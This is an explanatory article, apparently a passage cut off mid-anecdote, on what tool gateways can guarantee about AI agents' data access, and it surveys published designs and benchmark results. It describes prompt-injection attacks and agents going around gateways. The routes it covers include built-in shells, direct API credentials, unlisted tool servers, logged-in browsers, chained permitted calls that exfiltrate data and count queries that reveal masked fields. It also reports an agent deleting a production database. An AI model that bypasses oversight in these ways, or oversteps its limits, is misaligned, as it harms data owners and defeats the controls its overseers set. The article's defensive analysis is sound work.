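# What a tool gateway can and cannot guarantee when an AI agent has other routes to the same data

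## What is a tool gateway, and how does an agent reach data through it?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so it can look things up and change things as well as write text. The tools connect to backends, which are the databases, ticket systems, payment services and other applications that hold an organisation's data or carry out its actions. A tool gateway is a service between the agent and those tools. It checks every call the agent sends it against a policy, then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to review, and records each decision.

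A tool gateway gives an organisation one place to set rules, withdraw access and read a log, instead of a separate arrangement for every tool. But the rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway, so its protection depends on whether the agent can reach the same data another way.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text and, as Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains, "never runs anything on its own". To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a standard format for labelled data. A separate program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as more text.

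OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a user's message and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with the arguments from that call, then sends the output back to the model. The model writes a final answer or makes another call, which repeats the cycle. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, but the developer's code runs most of them.

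*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for a tool gateway, describes the tool call as the point at which text becomes action. The tool call is a natural place for a check because nothing outside the conversation has changed yet.

### Typed tools, raw actions and the Model Context Protocol

How much a single call can do depends on how the developer defines the tool. A typed tool, such as "look up one customer", has a fixed purpose and fixed arguments. OpenAI lets developers describe the arguments in a schema and offers a strict mode that keeps calls within it. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in anything the application already knows. For example, if the application knows which order a customer is discussing, the refund tool can leave the order number out of its arguments and ordinary code can supply it. The model then cannot name the wrong order, whatever it has read.

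A raw action is a free-form command, such as a shell command or a statement in the database language SQL, whose possible effects nobody has limited in advance. OpenAI supports tools that accept free text, and Anthropic publishes a ready-made shell tool that it has trained its models to use. Much of the appeal of such a tool is that it can replace dozens of typed ones.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol the de facto standard for connecting AI services. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client inside the agent's application asks a server for its list of tools,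 receives their names, descriptions and argument schemas, and later calls one of them. A gateway can take the server's place in this exchange, so the agent connects to it as it would to any other source of tools. The specification also allows the list to vary with the caller's permissions, so a gateway can leave out tools the caller may not use.

A tool can have a schema without being typed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains two examples with similar-looking definitions. One is a weather tool whose only argument is a city or zip code. The other runs SQL and takes a region and a query, both plain text. The query can hold any statement that the database account has permission to run, from reading one row to deleting a table. A gateway can easily confirm that the query is text, but it has to interpret the SQL to determine what the query would do.

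The current version of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, puts the tool's name in the header of each web request, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading the body. This helps with typed tools, where the name indicates most of what a call will do. In the SQL example, the region is also in a header, but the query is in the body. A gateway that read only headers could detect that an agent was running SQL in a certain region, but not what the SQL would do.

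MCP leaves much of the policy to whoever deploys it. The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. But the NSA noted in May 2026 that authorization was optional in the protocol, and that many implementations left out authentication. Gateways exist partly to add the controls these deployments lack.

### What the backend receives

A call arrives at the backend as a request with a credential attached, often a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any party in possession of it can use without further proof of identity. The backend checks that the credential is valid and covers the request, but it does not receive the conversation that led to the request. If a model issues a query to answer a customer's question, and later issues the same query because of instructions in a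 hostile email, the backend cannot tell the two apart.

Even the identity of the person behind a request can be lost. *MCP Gateway*, an engineering post from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes an early test in which a tool worked on an engineer's own machine but failed through a central gateway. The receiving service had logged the tool server's account as the caller instead of the engineer's. The cause was a common arrangement in which each service authenticates only the service that calls it directly, so if service A calls B and B calls C, C can identify B but not A. The reason for a request is even harder to pass along. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) requested advice on how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, among other questions, in their paper for the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

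The missing reasons matter because outsiders can influence them. In prompt injection, text in material the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. David C says this works because models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforce no boundary between instructions and data. Training and filtering can lower the success rate, but David C doubts that they will ever remove the weakness, and recommends limiting the system's actions by means that do not rely on the model.

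Kodathala's measurements support the same conclusion. The study tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each, and counted a scenario as a failure if the model emitted the dangerous call even once. Among the models that completed the whole set, one resisted all eight attacks and the weakest resisted three. The most expensive model resisted four.

Least privilege, one of the limits that David C has in mind, is a much older idea than AI agents. It means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, so that a mistaken or manipulated request can do little. The NSA describes a failure to apply it in an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. Users gave the tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private content into public view. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent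 than to ordinary software, because the developer may not know in advance which actions a task will require. Booth and colleagues also list this as an open question.

### One call through a gateway

In an invented example, a retailer's support staff work with an agent. A customer writes in about a missing parcel, a staff member passes the question to the agent, and the model emits a call to a typed tool that looks up one customer and takes only a customer number as its argument. The staff member and the agent need the address and order history but not the card details, so the tool returns the record with its payment fields masked.

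Two published designs, Kodathala's aiAuthZ and the specification in *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), show what can happen between the call and the record.

The gateway first checks identity. In OpenPort, the agent presents a token, and the gateway checks that the token is valid and unrevoked and, if the operator requires it, that the request comes from a permitted network address. Kodathala also verifies the user. Each user message carries a cryptographic signature, a single-use number and a timestamp, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. An email that claims to come from the store manager therefore gains no authority from that claim. It can still mislead the model into misusing the logged-in staff member's authority, and only the gateway's later checks limit that misuse.

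Next the gateway looks up the tool. Both designs refuse by default, so a caller can use only the tools that the policy lists for it. The gateway then checks the arguments. The customer number must have the right form, and the customer must belong to the part of the business that this agent serves. Zhu and colleagues require the gateway to use its own records to confirm where the customer belongs, because an identifier inside the call could be wrong or forged.

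Rules on a tool call's arguments can block attacks, but they can also block legitimate requests. Kodathala tested aiAuthZ on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. The policy blocked all seven calls that two models made to further the attacker's goals. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80%.

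Before forwarding a call, the gateway can restrict which records it covers or how many days of history it may request. Masking happens after the backend returns the full record. The gateway (or the tool behind it) removes the payment fields and passes on the rest, so the card number never enters the model's context through this call. OpenPort recommends also telling the agent which fields are missing.

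A rate limit restricts repeated calls, because a lookup that discloses one customer record would copy most of the database if it were run over every customer number. Zhu and colleagues put this check early, before the gateway examines the tool. Kodathala puts it last and does not count refused calls, so that an attacker cannot use up the allowance with requests that were bound to fail.

A lookup would normally need no approval, but a call that changes something might. OpenPort turns such a call into a draft for a person to approve, unless the operator has opened a time-limited window for automatic execution. The gateway then forwards the permitted call to the backend. In some designs, a credential broker holds secrets on the agent's behalf and adds the password or token only at this point, so the agent never has it. aiAuthZ can also forward calls, but by default it returns a verdict and leaves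 the agent's own software to run the call.

Finally, the gateway logs the decision and the reason for it. Kodathala links each log entry to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, so a later alteration shows up as a break in the chain. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none.

Zhu and colleagues express the decision to allow a request as a conjunction, which in words is:

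*Allow = valid identity ∧ permitted network ∧ within rate limit ∧ permitted tool ∧ permitted data ∧ correct organisational boundary*

The gateway refuses a call if any term is false, and the first term to fail determines the error code that the agent receives. No term refers to what the model was trying to do. In Kodathala's measurements, the checks took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to produce the call.

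### Snap's gateway

Snap runs a gateway of this kind. Its first version was a small program on each employee's computer, which became awkward once there were more than about ten MCP servers to run and log in to. Snap then moved to a central service, with a core built by Docker, a software firm. The gateway now covers more than 60 MCP servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, 2026, people and Casper, Snap's in-house agent, made about 1.6 million calls through it, and automated workloads made several million more. These figures leave out any calls that bypassed the gateway, because its records cover only the calls that reach it.

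Snap's central rule is that an agent acting for a person can call a restricted tool only if both of them are allowed to use it. If Casper may use one team's tool but the person asking is not on that team, the gateway blocks the call. It also blocks the call when the person has access and the agent does not. The rule prevents people from using an agent to reach tools they aren't allowed to use, and it prevents the agent from automatically getting a person's full access.

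To apply the rule, the gateway must reliably identify the original requester and the agent making the call. Snap's engineers built a token that names both. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and they must verify that person first. When a request starts as a Slack message, these services check Slack's signature on the message and look up the sender.

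Each registered agent starts with read-only permissions and can be granted others. Using a destructive tool requires approval from both the agent's team and the tool's owner. Credentials for outside services such as Jira stay in a system that Snap's security team runs separately from the gateway and the tool servers. The gateway records calls, authorizations and denials, so staff can trace who requested what.

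### What else the retailer's agent has

The invented retailer's gateway works as intended, and a call to the customer lookup returns one record without the card details. But the agent has other ways to reach the data. It has a shell on the machine where it runs, and a file in its workspace holds a database password. It can also open a nightly export of the retailer's data, and it has a raw SQL tool that runs a statement once a person has confirmed it.

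## What does a gateway guarantee, and on what condition?

A tool gateway guarantees that no call it receives goes ahead unless the policy allows it. But an organisation usually wants a guarantee about its data, which depends on everything the agent can do, through the gateway or otherwise. The condition that connects the two guarantees comes from 1970s work on operating systems.

### The reference monitor

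*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a component called a reference monitor. It stands between a computer's files and the people and programs that use them, and allows or refuses each access according to a set of permissions. The system must invoke the reference monitor on every access, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

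The requirement to check every access is called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its principles for designing secure systems. Another is fail-safe defaults, under which a program gets access only if someone has granted it. OpenPort and aiAuthZ follow the second principle when they refuse any tool the policy does not list.

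A gateway applies the same idea to tool calls, and its designers can do a lot to prevent tampering. Kodathala keeps aiAuthZ's policy, signing keys and stored secrets on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent cannot rewrite the rules that restrict it. A permission check inside the agent's own program is weaker, because an attacker who takes over the program also takes over the check. However, anyone who takes over the gateway's machine defeats the design, and could rewrite the whole audit log with an unbroken chain of hashes. Operators would notice the change only if they had stored the latest hash elsewhere.

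A gateway is easier to verify than an agent because its decisions come from ordinary code and written rules. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) present this kind of checkpoint, which they call out-of-band policy enforcement. They planted faults in its code, and their tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour on the cases they tried. Verifying the policy engine is not enough, because a connector has to translate each request and response into terms the policy can refer to, such as a customer or a field. The policy cannot cover any field the connector leaves out. Tools often provide little information to help with this translation. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output.

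A gateway cannot by itself ensure that the agent always calls it. On a single computer, the processor and operating system can force every program's file accesses through a monitor. But a tool gateway is a separate service that acts only on the calls it receives, and whether the agent's calls go there depends on the network, the credentials and the other software around it.

### Closure

An agent can often get the same result in several ways, so a deployer needs to know whether the gateway covers all of them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, define a condition for this. Their own system, SpecHarness, turns an agent's written instructions into checks on its work, but the definition applies equally well to a gateway. An action is closed if and only if every available route to an equivalent effect is either governed or denied. For an action *a*:

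*Closed(a) ⇔ for every available route r: if r can produce an effect equivalent to a, then r is governed as a, or r is denied*

"Governed as *a*" means that the route goes through the same authorization procedure as *a*. This is stricter than requiring the route to pass through the gateway. If the retailer's policy forbids reading card numbers, the gateway must also refuse a SQL statement that selects them. A gateway that checked only that the query was text before forwarding it would leave the route ungoverned.

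If an action is closed, the gateway prevents its effect by refusing the call. The agent may look for another way to produce the same effect, but any route that avoids the authorization check is not governed, so by the definition it must be denied. The agent therefore has no usable route left. Without closure, the refusal blocks only one of the agent's routes.

The definition applies to each action separately, so it is useful even for systems that nobody can close completely. The retailer might close "issue a refund" by having the payment service accept refund requests only with a credential that the gateway alone holds, but leave "read a customer's address" open through the nightly export. If the gateway refused both actions, the agent could still read the address in the export but would have no other way to issue the refund.

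The terms "equivalent" and "available" in the definition require judgement. The nightly export can be up to a day out of date, so it may be a poor substitute for a live query about stock levels. But a card number stays valid for years, so yesterday's copy is as damaging as today's. A route counts as available even if nobody has written it down. Li and colleagues limit their claim that nothing bypasses their checks to actions whose routes they have mapped. The claim also depends on their chosen notion of equivalence and on the trusted components working correctly, and it excludes undeclared external channels.

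Closure can be hard to achieve even in a workspace that researchers control. Li and colleagues derived 250 mandatory requirements across 87 tasks, all of which software could check. Of these, 110 (44%) concerned actions that the researchers could close. For the other 140, SpecHarness let the agent act in an isolated channel and checked the result afterwards. That works for a badly formatted file, which the agent can write again, but not for a disclosure, because the model has read the data before the check runs.

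### One open route in the retailer's system

The retailer might make two statements about its support agent:

- No gateway call returns payment data.
- The agent cannot read payment data.

Although the two statements sound alike, the masking rule on the customer lookup supports only the one about the gateway. If the agent uses the password in its workspace to query the database directly, the database accepts the valid credential and returns the full record, including the card number. The gateway has not malfunctioned, and still no gateway call returns payment data, but the statement about the agent is false.

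The statement covers every route around the gateway, so one open route makes it false. If the retailer deleted the password file, the agent could still open the nightly export. Closing only some of the routes is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer for an attacker to exploit or a model to use by mistake.

The gateway's other controls also apply only to calls made through it. A cap of 100 lookups an hour does not slow an agent that opens a file containing every customer's record. The gateway's log would correctly show no gateway calls for payment data, but an auditor who read it as a record of everything the agent had done would wrongly conclude that the agent had not accessed that data.

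### What the published designs assume

This condition is explicit in the published gateway designs, usually as an assumption. Zhu and colleagues assume that OpenPort's gateway is the only enforcement point reachable from outside, and that the agent cannot reach the application's databases directly. Millstone and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot bypass the mediated path, and they leave any route around it out of scope. They also warn that hiding a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the agent can still call it.

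An agent program that keeps its own shell, file or web tools can act without going through the gateway. Kodathala holds whoever deploys aiAuthZ responsible for closing this bypass, and supplies several aids for doing so.

The model that Millstone and colleagues use for their proofs makes clear what is lost when the assumption fails. With complete mediation, anything that happens must fall within two limits:

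*possible outcomes = what the credential permits ∩ what the policy permits*

On an open route, the gateway's policy does not apply, and the agent can do whatever the credential permits. This can be much more than the policy allows, since organisations often install a gateway because their credentials are broader than any one task requires.

A designer can reasonably assume complete mediation, since a gateway's code cannot check how somebody else has configured a firewall. But the proofs and test results depend on that assumption. An organisation that installs OpenPort but leaves its database reachable from the agent's machine cannot rely on OpenPort's guarantees for that database.

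### How well gateways control the calls they receive

There is good evidence that a gateway enforces its policy on the calls that reach it. The 15 models in Kodathala's tests varied widely in how many attacks they resisted by themselves, but no attack succeeded against any of them with aiAuthZ in place. This result was partly due to the test's design, since each attack needed a tool reserved for the system's owner, the test identified the caller as someone else, and the policy refused such callers. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy blocking a tool it forbids is unsurprising. But the test does show that, with aiAuthZ, the outcome no longer varied from model to model.

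In one of two more informative experiments, Kodathala hid an instruction in the middle of a harmless log, telling the model to send data out, and lengthened the log from about 500 to 48,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two of the five models made the dangerous call at every length, and two others refused with the shortest log but made the call with at least one longer log. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts because its rules do not depend on the surrounding text.

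The other experiment tested which parts of the design mattered, using nine cases from a published study of agents that had gone wrong. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. In the other five, someone impersonated the owner and asked for something the owner was allowed to do, such as running a shell command. The arguments-only version couldn't block these requests without also blocking the owner's, because it didn't check who was asking.

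The seven calls that aiAuthZ blocked in the AgentDojo banking test are weaker evidence of protection, because neither of the two models completed an attack in 20 attempts even with no defence. aiAuthZ blocked the calls using a list of known payees, and any other gateway with the same list would have blocked them too.

Millstone and colleagues ran a larger evaluation of 3,621 trials. They wrote 71 tasks for agents using simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. Their checkpoint can refuse a call, narrow a query before it reaches the backend, and remove or mask parts of the response. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. The table shows results for four models under three conditions. Another model judged the outcomes in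 the last two rows.

| Outcome | No data-handling rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same six rules plus enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
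| Allowed work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt mostly led the models to leave protected data out of their answers, but did little to stop them from reading it. Enforcement prevented them from reading it. When Millstone and colleagues gave equal weight to each family of similar tasks, the benefit of enforcement was smaller but still large. The failure rate was 41.2 percentage points lower than with the prompt alone (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

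Another test used a second model to review the agent's messages after the tools had run. With this reviewer, the failure rate was 58.6% on the one model tested, because the data had already entered the context and the changes had happened.

Enforcement also reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled by about 18 percentage points. This figure is not an estimate of how often the checkpoint would obstruct ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks to which the policy would apply. On 12 of the 71 tasks, the correct response was to refuse or hold the call. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to support such an estimate.

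A fault in the simulated backend affected 116 trials in the main comparison. After the checkpoint had combined the agent's query with the policy's restrictions, the backend sometimes ran a broader query than it should have. Excluding those trials changed the estimated benefit only slightly, to 40.5 points. The fault shows how a correct policy decision can still lead to the wrong result if another component processes it incorrectly.

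### When a gateway is present but the policy is not

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven widely used MCP gateways on how they present tools to an agent. Four are "flattened" gateways, which give the agent the full list of tools at the start. The other three are "hierarchical" and give it a few search tools, which it uses to find the rest when needed. The benchmark has 524 tasks, and the main experiments used 450, divided equally among ordinary tasks, direct attacks in the user's request, and indirect attacks hidden in tools or in the data they return.

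The table shows average results by type of gateway. The OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw are two programs for running agents.

| Model and agent program | Ordinary tasks completed, flattened | Ordinary tasks completed, hierarchical | Indirect attacks successful, flattened | Indirect attacks successful, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.3% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 19.6% |
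| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 87.2% | 85.1% | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 86.7% | 71.8% | 42.5% | 15.6% |

Indirect attacks succeeded less often with hierarchical gateways in all three settings. Some of the difference arose because agents using these gateways failed more often at tasks of every kind. With GPT-5.1, one hierarchical gateway had an attack success rate of only 11.3%, but the agent completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4 gives a fairer comparison because it completed about as many ordinary tasks with either type of gateway. With that model, the hierarchical design reduced successful indirect attacks by about a third.

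Almost all of that reduction was in attacks hidden in the tools. An agent that searches for tools is less likely to read a malicious tool's description. The design made little difference to attacks hidden in returned data or to direct attacks. Under GPT-5.4, direct attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time with flattened gateways and 44.7% with hierarchical ones.

Zheng and colleagues ran the gateways in their default configurations and did not test an authorization policy, so these figures don't measure how well the products enforce one. They do show that routing calls through a gateway is not enough to govern them. Every call in the benchmark went through a gateway, and even the safer design let through about three in ten indirect attacks on the stronger model. The near-zero failure rates in the other studies came from rules written to fit the tasks.

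### Staying within the policy and staying within the request

A call can comply with the policy and still have little to do with what the user asked for. If the retailer's policy lets the support agent look up orders and issue refunds, it permits a refund even when the user has only asked about a missing parcel, which does not justify one. A gateway could therefore offer two different guarantees, one that no call exceeds the standing policy and another that no call exceeds the current request.

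*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates the two with a layer on top of OpenPort. The layer derives a short-lived intent certificate from each user request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request calls for, the records it concerns and the largest effect it justifies. The gateway hides tools that the certificate does not cover and checks each proposed call against the certificate before acting on it. The certificate comes only from the user's message, so an instruction in an attached document should not widen it.

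The guarantee about standing policy is easy to prove. The gateway accepts a call only if OpenPort's policy allows it and the certificate allows it:

*accept ⇒ allowed by standing policy ∧ allowed by certificate*

A bad certificate can fail to narrow the agent's authority, but it cannot widen it, because each call must still pass the policy check. This holds even if an attacker controls the model that writes the certificate, as long as every call goes through the gateway.

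The guarantee about the request also requires that the certificate be no broader than what the user asked for, and that the gateway's estimate of a call's effect cover everything the call will do. The design ensures neither. The certificate is usually a language model's interpretation of ordinary language, and Zhu and Wang found that this interpretation was the weak point in tests of three open-weight models. The models identified the general kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records or limits in only 18% to 58%.

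Zhu and Wang then ran 306 end-to-end trials, giving each model 34 invented tasks three times each. In 198 trials, the task was an attack or an ambiguous request. None of these 198 trials led to a completed unsafe action, but in 40 the gateway accepted an unsafe draft for a person to review. In 24 of those 40, the agent had entered a larger amount than requested. If the request was to record 23.50, for instance, a draft for 2,350 would still be an ordinary "create" action that the standing policy allows, and only a precise certificate would catch it. In the other 16, a deceptive tool description had led the agent to an action that looked like an ordinary "create".

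A draft has not changed anything yet, but a busy reviewer may approve it, so Zhu and Wang count it as authority the system should not have granted.

The certificates probably contributed little to the absence of unsafe actions. In a separate check with 176 scripted tasks, OpenPort without certificates also allowed no unsafe action to complete, because it turns risky changes into drafts. The agents also completed so little that they had few opportunities to do harm. In the 108 trials with harmless tasks, they completed none without review and produced a usable draft in 36. Most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call.

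Zhu and Wang also reanalyzed the recorded trials using stricter certificates, with tighter checks on limits. This eliminated the unsafe drafts, but the share of harmless tasks that produced a usable draft fell from 33% to 14%. So at present, a deployer can rely on a gateway much more to keep calls within the standing policy than to keep them within the user's request.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

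A gateway that judges each call separately can allow every step of a harmful plan. An agent may need permission to read confidential documents and to email people outside the organisation. If it reads a document and then emails the contents to someone outside, it has used both permissions as granted. Kodathala lists this among the problems that aiAuthZ does not solve.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that the gateway keep a record of what the agent has done in the session and check each new request against it. The policy lists prohibited combinations of actions. For example, once the agent has read a confidential document, the gateway blocks it from sending external messages. Rules can also cover longer sequences, since an attacker may put harmless steps between the damaging ones. If one agent hands part of its task to another, the second inherits all the restrictions and can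 only add to them.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's session after its first legitimate call, so that the results would not depend on how well models resist manipulation. The restrictions reduced the success rate of data-theft attacks in AgentDojo from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The system also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in the InjecAgent benchmark. It was less effective against harm that needs only one permitted call. Checking each call against a purpose declared at the start of the session reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%.

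The restrictions also reduced the share of work that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, across 949 pairings of a task with an attack. Muruaga proves that no prohibited combination can get through, but the proof covers only the combinations that someone has listed. It also requires the gateway to decide on requests one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could each pass before the gateway had recorded the other. The gateway's history covers a single session, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent that reads a document in one session and sends the email in the next.

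### Masked data that the agent can still work out

Masking can fail because the gateway misses a sensitive value. If the retailer's database has a field for card numbers, the gateway can remove that field every time. But a customer may have typed a card number into a complaint, and then the gateway has to detect it in free text by its pattern. Millstone and colleagues describe pattern masking as best effort. In their tests, adding it to the other controls raised the share of trials without a failure from 88.6% to 100% on one model, but they caution that the result covers one set of tasks and does not guarantee that masking will find every sensitive value.

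An agent can sometimes infer missing data even when the gateway removes all of it. In four of the 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that had never entered its context. The agent worked out the address from the person's name and the organisation's address format. Two of these cases account for the 0.2% failure rate in the table above.

In another trial, the agent could not see a masked email field but could still filter records by it. It asked how many records matched one fragment of text, then tried narrower fragments, and worked out the field's contents from the counts. Each query was permitted, and no response included the protected value. Researchers have known of this problem in statistical databases for decades. Possible defences include rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups and limiting the number of related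 queries, but Millstone and colleagues did not test any of them.

For the retailer, this means that "no gateway call returns payment data" is also narrower than it may seem. It means that the responses contain no payment fields, but it does not rule out an agent deducing something about a customer's payments from the remaining fields or the number of results.

### Wrong policies and misused authority

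A gateway enforces its policy, including any mistakes in it. Millstone and colleagues divide their policy into two levels. The owner of the data sets the limit on what any agent may do, and the person who builds an agent can tighten that limit but never loosen it. This protects the owner from a careless builder, but the design has no protection against the owner's own mistakes. Software can detect rules that contradict each other or have no effect, but it cannot tell that the owner forgot to exclude a group of customers.

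A rule can be too narrow or too broad. The payee list in Kodathala's banking test was too narrow for one legitimate payment, and a user would have noticed the failure. A rule that is too broad causes no failed calls, so it can stay in place until someone exploits it.

The gateway also cannot reliably prevent harm from actions the user is authorized to take. aiAuthZ's identity check does not prevent such harm when a hostile email misleads the agent. Kodathala treats an owner's deliberate destructive actions as out of scope, since the owner has permission to take them.

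At the retailer, a hostile message from one customer might lead the agent to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The staff member's login is genuine, the lookup is a permitted tool, and both customers belong to the part of the business that the staff member serves. The lookup meets every condition in OpenPort's formula for allowing it. A certificate naming only the first customer could stop it, or a rule limiting each lookup to the customer whose message is open. Without such a restriction, the gateway allows the call and records it as legitimate.

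## What other routes to the same data can an agent have?

A gateway that refuses a call prevents the effect only if the agent has no other open route to it, so a deployer needs to know which routes exist. They fall into eight classes: tools built into the agent's program, direct interfaces to the backend, additional tool servers, logged-in browsers, infrastructure tools, copies of the data, other agents, and code that runs inside the backend. The classes differ in what makes them possible and in what the gateway would log.

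On a governed route, the log can be detailed. For example, the system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) records each call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the record to the request. On an open route, the gateway records either nothing or a call that does not show what the agent read.

### Tools built into the agent's program

Many programs for running agents include their own shell, file and web tools. These tools have the permissions of the account that runs the program, and connecting a gateway does not turn them off. When Kodathala left the built-in tools on in two such programs, the model used them for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway, so the gateway's log would have been empty. The computer may keep a history of shell commands, but *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) rates that history as an unreliable audit trail.

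An agent's tools can overlap even when one team controls all of them. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent that the Brazilian company Zup built for software developers. CodeGen has separate tools for reading files, editing them and running shell commands. The team found that blocking direct file deletion achieved little while the shell was unrestricted, because a shell command can also delete a file. They concluded that a restriction must cover every tool that can have the same effect. Zup can now disable the shell, block particular commands or require a developer to confirm each one, and CodeGen logs every shell command. The team still lists consistent rules for overlapping tools as an open problem.

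CodeGen's approval mode asks for confirmation before edits and shell commands but not before reads, on the grounds that reading a file cannot change anything. That makes sense for preventing damage, but it also lets the agent use the read tool without approval to get data the deployer wants to keep confidential.

### Direct interfaces to the backend

Most business applications have an application programming interface (API) that other software uses to read and change records, and a database accepts connections from any client with a valid login. A gateway's typed tools often call these interfaces. An agent that can run code can also call them directly if the network allows the request and the agent has a working credential.

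Deployers have a reason to give agents a terminal and API credentials, because agents get more done with them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 729 tasks across the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. One agent had ready-made MCP tools, and another had a terminal, a file system and credentials for the platform's API. Across four models, the terminal agent completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, and the agent with MCP tools completed 33% to 39%.

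Most of the terminal agent's advantage came from being able to send any request, rather than from the terminal itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent whose only tool sent arbitrary requests to the API completed 73.5% of the tasks, slightly more than the terminal agent's 72.7%. A deployer could put such a tool behind a gateway and log every request, but each request would be a raw action, so the gateway would have to determine its effect.

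When the agent calls the API directly, the gateway logs nothing. The backend may log the request, but it looks like any other request from the account that owns the credential. Bechard and colleagues consider the credential a better point of control than the command line. If a deployer permits even one command that can send web requests, the agent again has access to the whole API.

### A second tool server

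A gateway governs the tool servers behind it, but an agent program can connect to several servers at once, and a user can add one by editing a configuration file. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an industry survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The survey found servers that were missing from the central inventory. The 50.8% also includes developers with approved servers, so it does not measure how many developers bypass a gateway.

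A server on the user's computer runs with that user's permissions, so it can read the user's files without another login. It needs its own credential to reach a remote backend. Its calls do not appear in the gateway's log, although the server may keep a separate log.

These servers are easy to overlook. Many agent programs read configuration files from the project folder as well as the user's profile, so a project can define its own servers. The detector that Canale and Soulis built checks only the user's profile, so it misses servers defined in a project.

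### A logged-in browser

When a user signs in to a website, the browser stores cookies that identify later requests as coming from that user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) calls this stored state the session. An agent that controls the browser can act as the user on every site where the user is signed in, without knowing a password. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, Claude can work in the user's own Chrome, "where you're already signed in", or in a separate built-in browser.

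A browser session can also do things that the API cannot easily do. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, and the benchmark by Bechard and colleagues included ten tasks that required this. The terminal agent failed all ten with every model. It found what looked like the right API address and received a success message, but the switch depended on cookies in the browser session. The browser agent needed two clicks and succeeded 95% of the time. An agent in an administrator's browser may therefore also have other users' access.

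The gateway logs none of this. The application's log records who signed in, but may not show whether that person or the agent clicked.

### Tools that control the infrastructure

A database runs on machines, storage and networks that an administrator creates and deletes with separate tools. Those tools use a cloud account's permissions, so restricting the database account does not restrict them.

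*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Alexey Grigorev, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the database behind the DataTalks.Club course platform in February 2026. Grigorev was using the agent to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. The agent had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

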